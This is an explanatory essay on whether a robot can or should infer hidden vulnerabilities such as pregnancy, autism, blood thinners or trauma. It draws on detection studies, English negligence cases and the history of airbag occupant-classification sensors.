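Body temperature may change before a woman knows she is pregnant. Grant and Smarr (2022), in *Feasibility of continuous distal body temperature for passive, early pregnancy detection*, looked back at continuous temperature records from 30 people who had conceived. Night-time temperatures reached unusually high values a median of 5.5 days after the sex that led to conception, compared with 14.5 days for a positive pregnancy test. Since everyone in the group had become pregnant, the result doesn't give a false-alarm rate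 for people who hadn't.

Such early detection would be of limited use for setting contact force limits, because the risk from a blow to the belly is greatest late in pregnancy, when the woman usually knows she is pregnant and other people can often see it. The robot would also need data from her watch or ring, which she would normally have to choose to share.

### The Target story

The best-known claim about inferring pregnancy concerns the American retailer Target. Vice summarises the documented part, which comes from a 2012 article by Charles Duhigg in the *New York Times Magazine*. Andrew Pole, a statistician at Target, calculated a "pregnancy prediction" score from customers' records and their purchases of about 25 products, such as unscented lotion and certain vitamins.

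In the famous anecdote, a father complained that Target had sent his teenage daughter coupons for baby goods, and later learned that she was pregnant. Eric Siegel, a writer on predictive analytics who had introduced Duhigg to Pole, points out in Machine Learning Times that the story is anonymous. The AI Incident Database lists a 2020 rebuttal of the claim that Target knew before the father did.

Even if the story is true, it is about one customer. Target doesn't seem to have published how many pregnant customers the model missed, or how many customers who weren't pregnant received the same coupons. The case is reasonable evidence that a shop tried to infer pregnancy from purchases, but not of how well it worked. A robot in a corridor couldn't use the same method, because it has no shopping history for the people it meets.

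### The insult of a wrong guess

People also find it awkward to judge whether a woman is pregnant. In a poll of 2,000 public transport users reported by The London Economic, one in four had at some point not offered a seat to a woman who looked pregnant in case she wasn't. Seven per cent of women said they had been offered a seat by someone who wrongly thought they were pregnant. The Independent's report of the poll quotes a spokeswoman for Mama Mio, a pregnancy skincare brand that apparently commissioned it. The exact figures deserve some caution, but the fear of giving offence is plausible.

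Even with a low error rate, a robot that tries to recognise late pregnancy could raise more false alarms than it makes correct guesses, because few people are in late pregnancy at any moment. In a country with 10 births a year for every 1,000 inhabitants, the figure is about 3 in 1,000 for the last four months of pregnancy. If the robot considered only the 400 or so adult women among those 1,000 people and wrongly flagged 2% of those who weren't in late pregnancy, it would raise about 8 false alarms and make at most 3 correct guesses.

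A robot that wrongly guesses a woman is pregnant is unlikely to insult her if it only passes 20 centimetres farther away, because she probably won't notice. If it announces that it is giving an expectant mother more room, it makes the mistake public. Even when the guess is correct, the announcement could reveal a pregnancy that the woman has told nobody about.

### Autism is a poor proxy for sensitivity to noise

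The teenager in the corridor shows no visible sign of sensory sensitivity until the chime sounds. Researchers have tried to detect autism from behaviour, mainly to diagnose children earlier. *Early detection of autism using digital behavioral phenotyping* (Perochon, Di Martino and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 475 toddlers watched short films and played a bubble-popping game on a tablet whose camera recorded their gaze, expressions and head movements. The software recognised 43 of the 49 autistic children, but also flagged 63 of the 328 whose development was typical.

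That is a good result for a screening tool that takes several minutes with a cooperative child. But autism is an imperfect guide to whether a robot's chime will hurt someone's ears. If the robot were quieter only for autistic people, many of them wouldn't need it, and many other people who are sensitive to sound would get no protection. Suppose that 1% of people are autistic and 2% have hyperacusis. Even if 69% of autistic people have hyperacusis, the highest rate reported, a perfect autism detector would find only about a third of the people with hyperacusis.

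### Faces, voices and wristbands

A robot could try to detect distress instead, for example from facial expressions, but *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, concluded that facial movements alone are not a reliable guide to emotion. Adults scowl in only about 30% of the cases in which they are angry, and they also scowl when concentrating. Non-autistic observers often find autistic people's expressions harder to read, so software that learns from those observers' labels may well do worst with autistic people, whom it is meant to protect.

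Recognising emotion from a voice has similar problems. A scream or a sob is fairly distinctive, but developers have used recordings of actors to train much of the software that detects subtler emotions. Some people also go silent when they are overwhelmed.

Physiological signals can give a warning before a person acts. Imbiriba, Demirkaya and colleagues (2023), in *Wearable Biosensing to Predict Imminent Aggressive Behavior in Psychiatric Inpatient Youths With Autism*, used wristbands to record pulse, sweating and movement in 70 young people. Their best model predicted aggressive behaviour, including self-injury, three minutes ahead with an AUC of 0.80. That would be more than enough time to silence a robot. But these were hospital patients with frequent outbursts, and aggression isn't the same as distress. A stranger's robot also has no access to data from a wristband.

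### Covered ears and flinches

A robot can respond to a person's reaction without identifying its cause. Software that already tracks the body could check whether both wrists stay close to the ears for half a second, or whether the person suddenly steps back when the chime sounds. This would work for someone with autism, a migraine or post-traumatic stress, or someone who just hates the noise. The software would sometimes mistake a person adjusting headphones for one in pain, and would miss someone carrying a box who can't cover their ears.

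The drawback is that harm has already begun by the time the person reacts. A flinch at a loud noise starts within about a fifth of a second. If the software needs another 0.3 seconds to detect it, the robot can stop a one-second chime halfway through, which reduces the sound energy by only 3 dB. The main benefit is that the robot can skip the next chime and stay quiet until the teenager has gone.

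For a collision, even the fastest reaction comes too late. In the spring model used earlier for contact forces, with reduced mass m and stiffness k, the time from first touch to peak force is

t = (π/2) √(m/k).

For the same 15-kilogram robot and adult chest as before, the force peaks about 33 milliseconds after contact. The person can't start to flinch that quickly, so the robot has to limit the force of the first bump in advance.

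## Which vulnerabilities can no sensor detect, and who answers for them?

No camera can detect a prescription, a thin bone or the memory of an assault. Under English negligence law, a robot's operator must take reasonable precautions for the kinds of people who are likely to be present, but doesn't have to identify which of them have these vulnerabilities. An operator who fails to take those precautions must pay for the whole of any resulting physical injury, however fragile the victim was.

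### Seven conditions without an outward sign

The figures in this table are approximate. The one for pregnancy again assumes 10 births a year for every 1,000 inhabitants.

| Condition | What can become dangerous | How common it is |
|---|---|---|
| Osteoporosis before a fracture | A fall from standing height; in severe cases, bending or lifting | 1 in 5 women and 1 in 15 men over 50 in the EU |
| Blood-thinning medication | A knock to the head | 1% to 5% of the population |
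| Haemophilia | A knock to the head, or a bump to a joint or muscle | 1 in 5,000 males, and few females |
| First three months of pregnancy | A bad fall, prolonged overheating, X-rays, some chemicals | 3 in 1,000 people at any moment |
| Pacemaker or implanted defibrillator | A strong magnet close to the chest | 1% of Americans |
| Epilepsy between seizures | Flashing light, for a few; a seizure beside a moving machine | 1 in 150 people |
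| Past trauma | An approach from behind, an unexpected touch, a blocked exit | 4% have had post-traumatic stress disorder at some time |

Failing to detect an early pregnancy probably matters little for a nudge, because the pelvis still shields the womb. Missing haemophilia is more serious, because the blood lacks a protein it needs to clot. In severe cases, a joint can bleed after a bump the person barely noticed. Preventive injections have made such bleeds much rarer in rich countries, but a robot can't tell whether someone has had theirs.

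A robot's magnets may endanger a person with an implant even if the robot exerts no force on them. A magnetic field of about 1 millitesla can switch a pacemaker to a fixed rate, or stop a defibrillator from giving a shock while the magnet is close. Robots have magnets in their motors and sometimes in their charging connectors. The field of a small magnet falls with roughly the cube of the distance, so a magnet that produces 8 millitesla at 5 centimetres produces about 1 millitesla at 10 centimetres. A designer can measure the field at the robot's surface and move or shield the magnet without knowing who has an implant.

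Even with electrodes on the scalp, a first routine recording between seizures shows epileptic activity in only about half of people with epilepsy. Triggers for someone with a history of trauma are often personal, such as a tone of voice or a hand on the arm, and a chat assistant can come upon one in an ordinary conversation.

### Who takes blood thinners

Anticoagulants are drugs that slow blood clotting. Doctors prescribe them mostly to prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. Direct oral anticoagulants (DOACs) have largely replaced warfarin, the best-known older drug.

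An estimated 2.2 million Americans took warfarin in 2020 and 5.4 million took a direct oral anticoagulant (DOAC), together about 2% of the population (Alkhezi, Buckley and Fanikos, 2024, *Trends in Oral Anticoagulant Use and Individual Expenditures Across the United States*). In Finland, nearly 5% of the population took an oral anticoagulant in 2022 (Aarnio, Huupponen and colleagues, 2023, *Reimbursement and use of oral anticoagulants during 2014–2022*). In the South Korean patient sample described in *Exploring bleeding in oral anticoagulant users*, only 1% took one, and nearly three-quarters of those users were 65 or over.

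A robot in a health centre would meet far more people taking drugs that reduce clotting than these averages suggest. *Short-term impact of preinjury antithrombotic therapy on outcomes in older trauma patients* found that half of 1,112 injured older people had been taking an anticoagulant or an antiplatelet drug, such as aspirin, which makes blood cells less sticky.

### Bleeding in the skull after a minor knock

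The brain shrinks with age, which stretches the veins that cross from its surface to the lining of the skull. A jolt can tear one of them, and the blood that collects under the lining presses on the brain. A blood thinner may let the vein bleed for longer, though it doesn't cause the tear.

Three hospital studies report rates for people who do and don't take anticoagulants. *Intracranial hemorrhage after head injury among older patients on anticoagulation* (Grewal, Atzema and colleagues, 2021) uses emergency department records from across Ontario. *Retrospective Review of Head Injury* (Lečnik, Samsa and colleagues, 2026) covers six years at one Slovenian hospital. *Risk stratification for significant acute traumatic intracranial hemorrhage in older adults* (Dubucs, Even and colleagues, 2026) follows patients in France, Monaco and Slovakia who had fallen from standing, off a chair or out of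 bed.

| Study | Patients | Bled, on anticoagulants | Bled, not on anticoagulants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grewal and colleagues | 77,834 aged 65 or over with a head injury | 8.2% (warfarin), 5.9% (DOACs) | 5.8% |
| Lečnik and colleagues | 12,299 of all ages with a head injury | 16.4% | 4.8% |
| Dubucs and colleagues | 1,620 aged 65 or over, scanned after a fall (larger bleeds only) | 4.0% | 4.8% |

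The Slovenian patients on anticoagulants were 81 on average and the others were 40, so age may explain part of the difference in bleeding. After Lečnik and colleagues adjusted for age, other illnesses and the type of accident, the odds of bleeding were 2.1 times as high for people on warfarin and similar drugs and 1.2 times as high for people on DOACs, though the DOAC result could be chance. In Ontario, warfarin users bled 36% more often than similar patients who took no anticoagulant, and DOAC users bled no more often.

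Even the adjusted figures depend on whom doctors chose to scan. The Slovenian hospital scanned only a quarter of its patients and counted the rest as free of bleeding. Its doctors scanned people on blood thinners more readily, so they would also have found more of the small bleeds in that group. When Lečnik and colleagues looked only at patients who had a scan, the result reversed, and people on anticoagulants had lower odds of bleeding. That comparison is also unfair, because people not on anticoagulants usually had a scan only if something already looked wrong.

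The Ontario data have a milder form of the same problem. Dividing bleeds by scans gives 9.1% for warfarin, 8.0% for no anticoagulant and 6.5% for DOACs, so the gap for warfarin narrows but remains. *Risk Factors for Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage in Older Adults* (2025) pooled 17 studies of ground-level falls, in which 6.8% of 22,520 patients bled, and found no significant effect of anticoagulants as a group. Warfarin probably raises the risk somewhat, while DOACs seem to add little to the risk an older person already runs after hitting their head.

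A robot would gain little from knowing everyone's prescriptions. In Ontario, 17% of the older patients took an anticoagulant, and they made up 18% of those who bled. A robot that was gentle only with them would have given no extra protection to the other 82% of those who bled. Frailty was no better a guide in the study by Dubucs and colleagues, where the larger bleeds occurred in 3.1% of robust patients, 5.2% of frail ones and 2.2% of severely frail ones. These differences could be due to chance.

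These percentages describe people who went to hospital, and most people who bump their heads never do, so they don't measure the risk from a nudge. Nearly all the older patients had fallen, so the main danger from a robot is that it could knock someone over. *Applying the Canadian Head CT Criteria to Older Adults* (2026) found significant bleeding even in 13 of 1,643 older people who had fallen without hitting their heads. The studies also provide little evidence about haemophilia, which Dubucs and colleagues excluded.

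Bleeding inside the skull can be hard to detect even after a fall. Of the 72 patients with larger bleeds in that study, 11 had no visible mark on the head and 15 had no symptoms. Dubucs and colleagues devised a checklist of eight signs that would have identified all 72, but doctors using it would still have had to scan 58% of all patients in the study. A robot that knocks an old man down should therefore call a person to look at him, even if he gets up and says he is fine. Bleeding that starts later is less of a worry. *Incidence and risk factors for delayed intracranial hemorrhage after mild brain injury* (Capsoni, Carpani and colleagues, 2025) found it in 33 of 1,596 patients on anticoagulants whose first scan had been clear, and none of the 33 needed surgery.

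### Why a better sensor would not help

A sharper camera shows the outside of a person more clearly, but it can't capture the missing facts. A person's prescriptions are in their medical record. Doctors measure bone density with low-dose X-rays while the patient lies still. A pregnancy test needs urine or blood. No instrument can detect which memories a particular smell or phrase brings back for someone.

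Some medical tests are poor guides to vulnerability. Lečnik and colleagues had clotting results for 114 patients on warfarin and similar drugs, and the average was about the same for those who bled as for those who didn't.

A hospital could give its robots access to patients' records, but these wouldn't cover visitors, and the robot would first have to know who each patient was. Even people with far more information than a robot find it difficult to judge who is vulnerable. *Head injury in older adults presenting to the ambulance service* examined whether British ambulance crews can tell at the scene which older patients are at risk of bleeding. Of the 2,111 patients whom crews took to hospital, 162 had bled. Chronic kidney disease and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel were among the factors associated with bleeding. A crew can ask about both or look for the pill packet, but a robot with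 two seconds in a corridor can't, though it might get some information from a medical bracelet or badge if the person chose to wear one.

Software can still make a statistical guess. A man of eighty is much more likely than a man of thirty to take a blood thinner or have brittle bones. A robot that is gentler with everyone who looks old will therefore protect many people whose condition it can't detect, but it will miss a woman of thirty with an implanted defibrillator.

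### People who think the robot has recognised them

Suppose the robot in the corridor slows down and swings wide for a man with a walking frame. A woman behind him, who takes the blood thinner warfarin but walks normally, concludes that the robot adjusts its movement for vulnerable people like her, so she doesn't step aside. The robot classifies her as an ordinary adult and passes her at full speed.

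Whether this makes a graded threshold worse than a single one depends on how many vulnerable people the robot recognises. Suppose, with invented figures, that its caution halves the risk for each of them, while each one it misses relaxes and runs twice the risk. If s is the sensitivity of the detector, the average risk, compared with a robot that treats everyone alike, is

s/2 + 2(1 − s).

This is below 1 only if s is more than two-thirds. Real people may relax much less than that, or not at all. But for a condition with no outward sign, s is close to zero, so even a little misplaced trust leaves people with that condition worse off.

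An operator can reduce the effect by posting a notice that the robot slows down only for wheelchairs and walking aids. Designers could also make the adaptation hard to notice, but then people who need more room won't know whether they will get it.

### A weakness that the employer knew about

English courts have long dealt with unseen weakness, mostly in cases about workplaces and streets. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1950), Edward Paris worked as a garage hand for a London borough and was practically blind in his left eye from a wartime injury. While he was dismantling a vehicle, he struck a bolt with a steel hammer, and a splinter of metal flew into his right eye and destroyed its sight. The council had not given him goggles, though it had known about his left eye since a medical examination the year before.

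The Court of Appeal found for the council because the worker's blindness in one eye didn't make a splinter any more likely to hit the other. It held that an employer had to consider whether an employee was more likely to be injured, but not whether the injury would be more serious. The House of Lords, then the highest court, reversed this by three votes to two. It held that an employer owes a duty to each employee individually, so a careful employer had to weigh what a splinter would do to this one. Lord Simonds accepted the principle but dissented on the result, partly because a witness with 37 years' experience had never seen a mechanic wear goggles for that kind of repair.

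Paris won because the council knew of his vulnerability, and a claimant can also win if the employer ought to have known. But an employer who knows isn't always liable. In *Withers v Perry Chain Co Ltd* (1961), an employee with dermatitis went back to work although both sides knew of a small risk that the dermatitis would return. The Court of Appeal found for the employer because the law doesn't generally oblige an employer to stop a willing adult from working.

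Inference could put a robot's operator in the council's position. If the robot's log marks a man as frail and the robot then passes him at its normal speed, his lawyer will argue that the operator knew he was frail. An operator might switch the detector off to avoid that argument, but this would be a poor defence if a reasonable operator would have expected frail people in the building anyway.

### A blind man on a London pavement

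In *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1964), the House of Lords considered an injury to a stranger. Workmen had dug a trench in a pavement and laid a long-handled tool across the path at a slant to keep people away from it. According to Quimbee's *Haley v. London Electricity Board*, the handle was eight or nine inches above the ground. A blind telephonist on his way to work missed it with his stick and tripped, and the fall left him deaf.

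The barrier was adequate for people who could see, and the lower courts held that the board owed no more. The Lords disagreed unanimously. About one person in 500 was blind, and everyone knew that blind people walked the streets alone, so the board should have expected a blind person to pass by. Protecting them would also have been cheap, since the Post Office already guarded its trenches with a light fence about two feet high.

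The board had objected that it would have to prepare for every conceivable infirmity. As CaseMine's *Haley v. London Electricity Board* explains, the Lords answered that blindness is a common and foreseeable condition, unlike a rare susceptibility, and that they required only what a reasonable operator would do. A fence would have protected every blind person who came past, and some sighted people who weren't looking, without the workmen having to know this man or watch for white sticks. Lord Reid, one of the judges, later applied similar reasoning to inattention in *Smith (formerly Westwood) v National Coal Board*, where he said that an employer must have in mind the normally inattentive worker as well as the careful one.

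### The thin skull

A third rule, the eggshell skull rule, concerns how much a careless person has to pay. A wrongdoer can't escape a claim for a broken skull by showing that the skull was unusually fragile. Omeri, in *The eggshell skull rule extended to ‘cracked skulls’*, traces the rule's usual wording to a 1939 judgment.

In *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), the court held employers liable even for a death that followed a small burn. In August 1950, a spray of molten metal burned a galvanizer on the lip. Quimbee's *Smith v Leech Brain Co Ltd* reports that the burn turned cancerous and that he died of the cancer in 1953. He had earlier worked at a gasworks for nine years, and the Estates Gazette reports that exposure to tar there had predisposed him to the disease. Nobody could have expected the burn to kill him, but the court held that the employers only had to foresee a burn. Because they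 had carelessly caused one, they were liable for its effect on him, including the cancer.

The rule sets the amount of damages only after a court has found negligence. Suppose a robot takes a corner at a speed that would be careless around anyone, and knocks over a woman on warfarin, who then bleeds into her brain. The robot's operator is liable for the bleed, even if a healthy worker would have had only a bruise. If the robot had instead been moving as carefully as a reasonable operator would require in that building, she might get nothing from a negligence claim for the same injury.

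### Ordinary fortitude

Courts are stricter about psychiatric harm. In *Bourhill v Young* (1942), a pregnant woman in Edinburgh was standing behind a tram when she heard a motorcyclist's fatal crash, and she later saw the blood on the road. She said the shock had made her ill, and her baby was stillborn. The House of Lords rejected her claim against the rider's estate. She had been outside the area of danger, and a road user may assume that people in the street have enough fortitude to bear the ordinary noises and sights of traffic.

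Under this test of ordinary fortitude, a defendant who didn't know of a claimant's special weakness is liable only if a reasonably robust person might also have suffered psychiatric illness. Once a claimant passes the test, the thin-skull rule makes the defendant liable for the full extent of the illness, even if the weakness made it worse. Claimants normally can't recover damages for fear or distress that doesn't amount to an illness.

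There is a large exception for people in physical danger. In *Page v Smith* (1995), a car crash left a man physically unhurt but revived an old fatigue illness. The House of Lords held that because the other driver should have foreseen a physical injury, it didn't matter whether a person of ordinary fortitude would have fallen ill. So if a robot's sudden voice brings back a woman's trauma, she will probably lose her claim unless the operator knew about the trauma or the voice could have made a robust person ill. But if the operator carelessly lets the robot nearly run her over, she may recover damages for the whole illness.

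### Who is likely to be in the corridor

An operator who applies *Haley* to contact starts by listing the people the robot can be expected to meet. People on blood thinners are 5 to 25 times as common as blind people were in that case. If 2% of passers-by take blood thinners, a robot that meets 100 people a day has an 87% chance of meeting at least one person who takes them on a given day. Osteoporosis is even more common among people over fifty.

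A robot that works for long enough will meet people with almost every vulnerability, so the probability of an encounter can't by itself determine what is foreseeable. Haemophilia affects about one person in 10,000, yet after 25,000 encounters the chance of having met someone with it is about 92%. Courts also consider how bad the injury would be and how burdensome it would be to prevent. Shielding a magnet or turning more slowly at a blind corner is a small burden, so a court can easily require it. A judge is much less likely to require a robot to move too slowly to deliver anything in order to protect one visitor in 10,000. If the operator took every reasonable precaution and the robot still hurts that visitor, the visitor bears the loss under negligence law.

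## What happened when cars began to classify their passengers?

Cars have sorted front-seat passengers by size for more than twenty years, which makes the airbag the longest real-world trial of a graded threshold based on inference. By 2008, airbags had almost stopped killing American children, mostly because manufacturers made airbags weaker and parents moved their children to the back seat. The sensors seem to have added little measurable benefit.

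### An airbag built for an unbelted man

In 1983, only 14% of American drivers wore a seat belt, according to *Special Crash Investigations*, a 2010 retrospective by NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. Regulators therefore wanted airbags to protect people without belts too. *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* (Kahane, 2006) explains that manufacturers had to crash cars into a rigid barrier at 30 miles an hour (48 km/h) with unbelted dummies representing average-sized men in the front seats. An airbag has to fill very quickly to cushion a man who is already flying forward, and some designs did so with great force.

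An airbag has fully inflated by the time an adult who sits well back reaches it, but it hits a child close to the dashboard while it is still inflating, when its force is greatest.

By 1 January 2009, investigators had confirmed 296 deaths caused by frontal airbags, according to NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009). These people would probably have survived the crash without the airbag. They were 191 children (including 29 babies in rear-facing seats), 92 drivers and 13 adult passengers. Of the adults, 33 drivers and 6 passengers were women no taller than 62 inches (157 centimetres). Over the same years, airbags saved an estimated 28,244 people (23,127 drivers and 5,117 front passengers).

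That is about 95 people saved for each one killed, but airbags helped and harmed different groups. Kahane reports that the first airbags significantly raised children's overall risk of dying. The airbag itself caused 146 of the 351 deaths among children up to 12 in frontal crashes in seats with these airbags. Among drivers, it caused 78 of 29,361. Ricardo Martinez, a physician who ran NHTSA at the time, later compared an airbag's power to a dose of medicine, which may need to be different for children.

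In the preamble to its later airbag rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000), NHTSA points out that what the victims had in common was being close to the airbag when it inflated. A rear-facing seat puts a baby's head near the airbag for the whole journey. Most of the older children were unbelted and slid forward when the driver braked, and short drivers often sat close to the steering wheel. An occupant's size was therefore partly an indication of how close they would be to the airbag, although NHTSA adds that small bodies are also easier to injure.

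### A weaker airbag for everyone

In March 1997, NHTSA let manufacturers replace the barrier crash for unbelted dummies with a sled test, which slows the dummies more gradually. Manufacturers could pass it with less gas in the airbag. Many also made the bag smaller, moved it farther from the passenger or changed how it unfolded. Manufacturers used the new test for the whole 1998 model year on models that made up about 70% of sales, and on nearly all models by the start of the next.

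This change lowered a single threshold and didn't require the car to know who was in the seat. Pressure changed modestly in the passenger airbags of models that switched tests. Peak pressure fell by an average of 13%, and pressure rose 18% more slowly.

NHTSA had expected airbags to kill 44% fewer children aged 1 to 12. It had also estimated that deaths among unbelted adults might rise by as much as 16%, because a large man could push through a softer bag and hit the steering wheel. Both results were better than predicted. From 1998 to 2003, airbags killed children at a rate 83% lower in cars certified by the sled test than in cars with the original airbags. Front-seat children's risk of dying in a frontal crash from any cause was 45% lower. Kahane found no significant change for adults and teenagers, with or without belts.

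A small loss of protection for adults could have gone unnoticed, but the conflict between protecting men and protecting children was evidently much milder than engineers had feared. The 83% may understate the effect of changing the airbag, because among models for which NHTSA had full information, about a fifth of the passenger airbags had not changed substantially when the manufacturer switched tests.

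### A gentle airbag or a sensor

In 1998 Congress ordered NHTSA to write a new rule to reduce the danger further. The agency published it in May 2000 and phased it in from September 2003 to September 2006. The rule gives manufacturers two main ways to protect young child passengers, which they may combine.

One option is an airbag gentle enough for a child right next to it. Testers place unbelted dummies of a three-year-old and a six-year-old with the chest or head against the dashboard, set off the airbag and measure the forces on the dummy. An airbag that can inflate at several strengths has to pass at those it would use in crashes of up to 16 miles an hour (26 km/h). The rule is stricter for a baby in a rear-facing seat, whose head is close to the dashboard in any crash. The airbag has to pass at every strength it might use with the baby present, in crashes of up to 40 miles an hour.

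The other is a sensor that recognises a child and switches the airbag off. It has to do so for dummies of a one-year-old, a three-year-old and a six-year-old in a range of child seats. Testers also sit the older two directly on the car seat, and place the three-year-old dummy on it in kneeling and standing positions. The airbag must also stay on for a dummy of a small woman, with only about 5% of women being smaller, so a manufacturer cannot pass by switching the airbag off for everyone.

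Most manufacturers chose the sensor, according to *Evaluation of the Certified-Advanced Air Bags* (Greenwell, 2013). The rule also allowed a system that would track the passenger's movement and switch the airbag off if they came too close. This system would have addressed the cause of the deaths most directly, but Greenwell reports that no manufacturer had used it by 2013.

Toyota pointed out during the consultation that a gentle airbag may spare a child serious injury when the sensor fails to detect the child. If a child is sitting on an adult's lap, a sensor that weighs the passenger may detect only an adult and leave the airbag on.

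Some companies favoured a tag in the child seat, a declaration in the terms used here, that would signal the car to switch off the airbag. Mercedes already offered such a system. NHTSA accepted that a tag might be more reliable than a sensor when people used it properly, but refused to rely on tags alone. A family might borrow an untagged seat, not know that tags existed or install one badly. Manual switches in pickup trucks had a similar weakness, because someone had to set them correctly for each passenger.

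### How a seat tells a child from a small woman

A simple seat sensor measures the load on the cushion and compares it with a cut-off. Some systems also measure how the load is spread. Billen, Federspiel and colleagues (1999), in *Occupant Classification System for Smart Restraint Systems*, describe one that checks whether the pressure pattern looks human and then assigns the person to one of four size ranges.

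The dummies in the official tests are fairly easy to separate by weight. The six-year-old dummy weighs 23.4 kilograms and a booster seat generally adds no more than 4.5, so the sensor has to switch the airbag off at about 28 kilograms. A small adult woman weighs about 46.

The gap narrows if the woman's feet rest on the floor, because the cushion then doesn't carry her full weight. If it carries 85%, for example, the sensor registers 39 kilograms. A tight belt also narrows the gap by pressing a child seat into the cushion. NHTSA tests child seats with belt tensions of up to 134 newtons. If both ends of the belt pulled straight down with that force, they would add the equivalent of 27 kilograms. A 15-kilogram child in an 8-kilogram seat could then register as 50 kilograms, more than the woman. A real belt pulls at an angle and adds less, but a sensor that measured only load could still fail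 to distinguish the two.

Engineers can correct for the belt if they measure its tension. Takano's *Development of occupant classification system* describes a Nissan sensor that makes this correction and also accounts for how the passenger's position changes the reading. Pressure patterns help too, but they are hard to test with dummies, which don't press on a cushion quite as people do. NHTSA therefore lets manufacturers use real children and women to test whether the sensor classifies them correctly. The volunteers sit in a parked car, with the airbag removed or otherwise made safe, while a technician watches an indicator light.

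The rule leaves a gap between the six-year-old and the small woman, which NHTSA and Greenwell call the gray zone. A nine-year-old may fall into it. Manufacturers decide whether the airbag inflates for such passengers, and may treat belted and unbelted ones differently. This avoids requiring more precision than the sensors had, but the same child may get an airbag in one car and not in another.

In October 2002, less than a year before the phase-in began, Automotive Fleet's *'Smart' Air Bags Fail Safety Tests* (2002) reported that at least three suppliers had withdrawn their systems for more development. One of them, Siemens, said that all its systems could be fooled by a passenger shifting around or a child in a heavy seat, but NHTSA kept to its timetable.

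### Errors on the road

A 19-year-old woman was wearing her seat belt in the front passenger seat when the car hit a tree. The car had classified her as a child and switched off her airbag. Her head struck the dashboard and she suffered permanent brain damage. Ivory and Ward (2014), in *Dangers Associated With In-Seat Occupant Sensing Systems*, report that she was as tall and heavy as the small woman in the official tests. They later had her sit in other cars of the same model and found that the airbag switched on or off depending on the angle of her thighs.

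A false alarm usually delays a robot by a few seconds, but this one left the woman without an airbag. Ivory and Ward think the airbag would have prevented the brain injury. They also report that NHTSA lets manufacturers bypass the sensor in crash tests, so a good test result for a small-woman dummy doesn't show that a real woman of that size would get an airbag.

Sensors can also fail long after they have passed their tests. Manufacturers announced at least three recalls in the United States in the spring of 2026:

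| Manufacturer | Date of report | Vehicles | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota (Lexus LX) | 24 March | 15,264 | The sensor misidentifies the passenger |
| Ford (Bronco Sport and Maverick) | 31 March | 3,170 | The airbag switches off for a seated passenger |
| Honda and Acura (many models) | 21 May | 98,892 | The airbag inflates for a child |

The Lexus fault comes from too little clearance in the seat frame, according to the recall summary *Front passenger air bag may not deploy properly/fmvss 208* (2026). The Ford total comes from TruckCodex's *Recall 26V201000*. Transport Canada lists the same fault and says the affected cars show a warning and a light that reads "Passenger Airbag OFF". An adult who noticed the light could move to another seat.

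Honda's recall, the newest of the three, covers cars from the 2016 to 2026 model years (NHTSA, 2026). BizzyCar's *May 2026 Honda and Acura Recall for Front Passenger Seat Weight Sensor* (2026) traces the fault to a supplier that temporarily changed the material of a circuit board. Humidity can then crack a small component and short-circuit the sensor. The system may then miss a child, or a baby in a child seat, and deploy an airbag that should have stayed off.

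These recall figures include every car that might have the fault, so they are not error rates. There seem to be no published figures on how often working sensors misclassify passengers in everyday use.

### How much did classification add?

Kahane's figures make it possible to separate the effect of weaker airbags from the effect of changes in behaviour. The table gives the rate at which airbags killed children aged 12 or under in crashes they could otherwise have survived.

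| Airbag and years | Children killed | Per billion vehicle-years |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 1990–1997 | 65 | 887 |
| Original, 1998–2003 | 75 | about 350 |
| Sled-certified, 1998–2003 | 15 | 62 |

The rate in cars with the original airbags fell by about 60%, probably mainly because parents moved children to the back seat after a large publicity campaign. More children also wore belts, and some parents pushed the front seat farther back. In the same years, the rate was 83% lower in cars with weaker airbags than in cars with the original ones. Together, the two changes amount to a fall of 93% before any car had to meet the advanced rule. The split between them is approximate because owners of older and newer cars may have differed in other ways.

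The pattern by age also suggests that moving children to the back seat, which parents could do without a sensor, helped reduce airbag deaths. In crash data from three states, the share of children up to age 3 who rode in front fell from 26% in 1995 to 8% in 2001, and airbag deaths in that age group fell by about two-thirds. Among children aged 8 to 12, the share in front fell only from 39% to 35%, and deaths fell only a little.

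Greenwell then compared cars certified under the advanced rule with the same models from the years just before. In the older group, 15 front-seat children died in frontal crashes, or 218 per billion vehicle-years. In the newer group, 12 died, or 207. The 5% difference could easily be due to chance. Both rates were far below the 992 that Kahane had found for the original airbags.

This doesn't show that the sensors were useless. Some cars in the older group already had seat weight sensors, which weakens the comparison. There were also few deaths left for a sensor to prevent. At Kahane's rate of 62 per billion vehicle-years, airbags would have killed three or four children in the newer cars in Greenwell's sample, so even a perfect sensor would have made a difference too small to detect among so few cases. From 2004 to 2011, NHTSA's investigators confirmed only one child killed by a passenger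 airbag in an otherwise survivable crash in a 2002 to 2009 model, and that car was not certified under the advanced rule.

The evidence on false alarms is also inconclusive. Greenwell found that the risk of death for front passengers of all ages was 2% higher in the newer cars, a difference that is not statistically significant. A standard calculation from the same counts shows that the true change could be anything from a 12% fall to an 18% rise. The national crash database doesn't record passengers' weight, so Greenwell couldn't judge whether the airbag should have inflated for children aged about 7 to 10.

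The weaker airbags also arrived much sooner. Within two years of NHTSA's 1997 decision, manufacturers had moved nearly all new models to the sled test, usually with weaker airbags. The advanced rule took more than six years to cover all new cars.

### When switching off becomes the greater risk

A modern airbag may protect a belted child better than no airbag. Sarfare, Maheshwari and Belwadi, in *Analysis of the interaction between child occupants and deploying frontal passenger airbag*, simulated 35-mile-an-hour crashes with a dummy of a six-year-old in the front seat of a 2012 Toyota Camry. When the dummy sat properly belted in a booster, the airbag raised the main head-injury score slightly, from 359 to 390, but cut the neck-injury score by 37%. When the shoulder belt was behind the dummy's back, the airbag cut the head score from 8,508 to 712 by keeping the head off the dashboard.

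According to the study, Volvo changed its advice in Europe after similar tests. The company used to tell parents to switch the airbag off for children under 140 centimetres, but for certain newer models it now recommends leaving it on for all forward-facing children. Babies in rear-facing seats are still at risk. The simulations also didn't include a completely unbelted child thrown against the dashboard, the situation in which early airbags killed most often.

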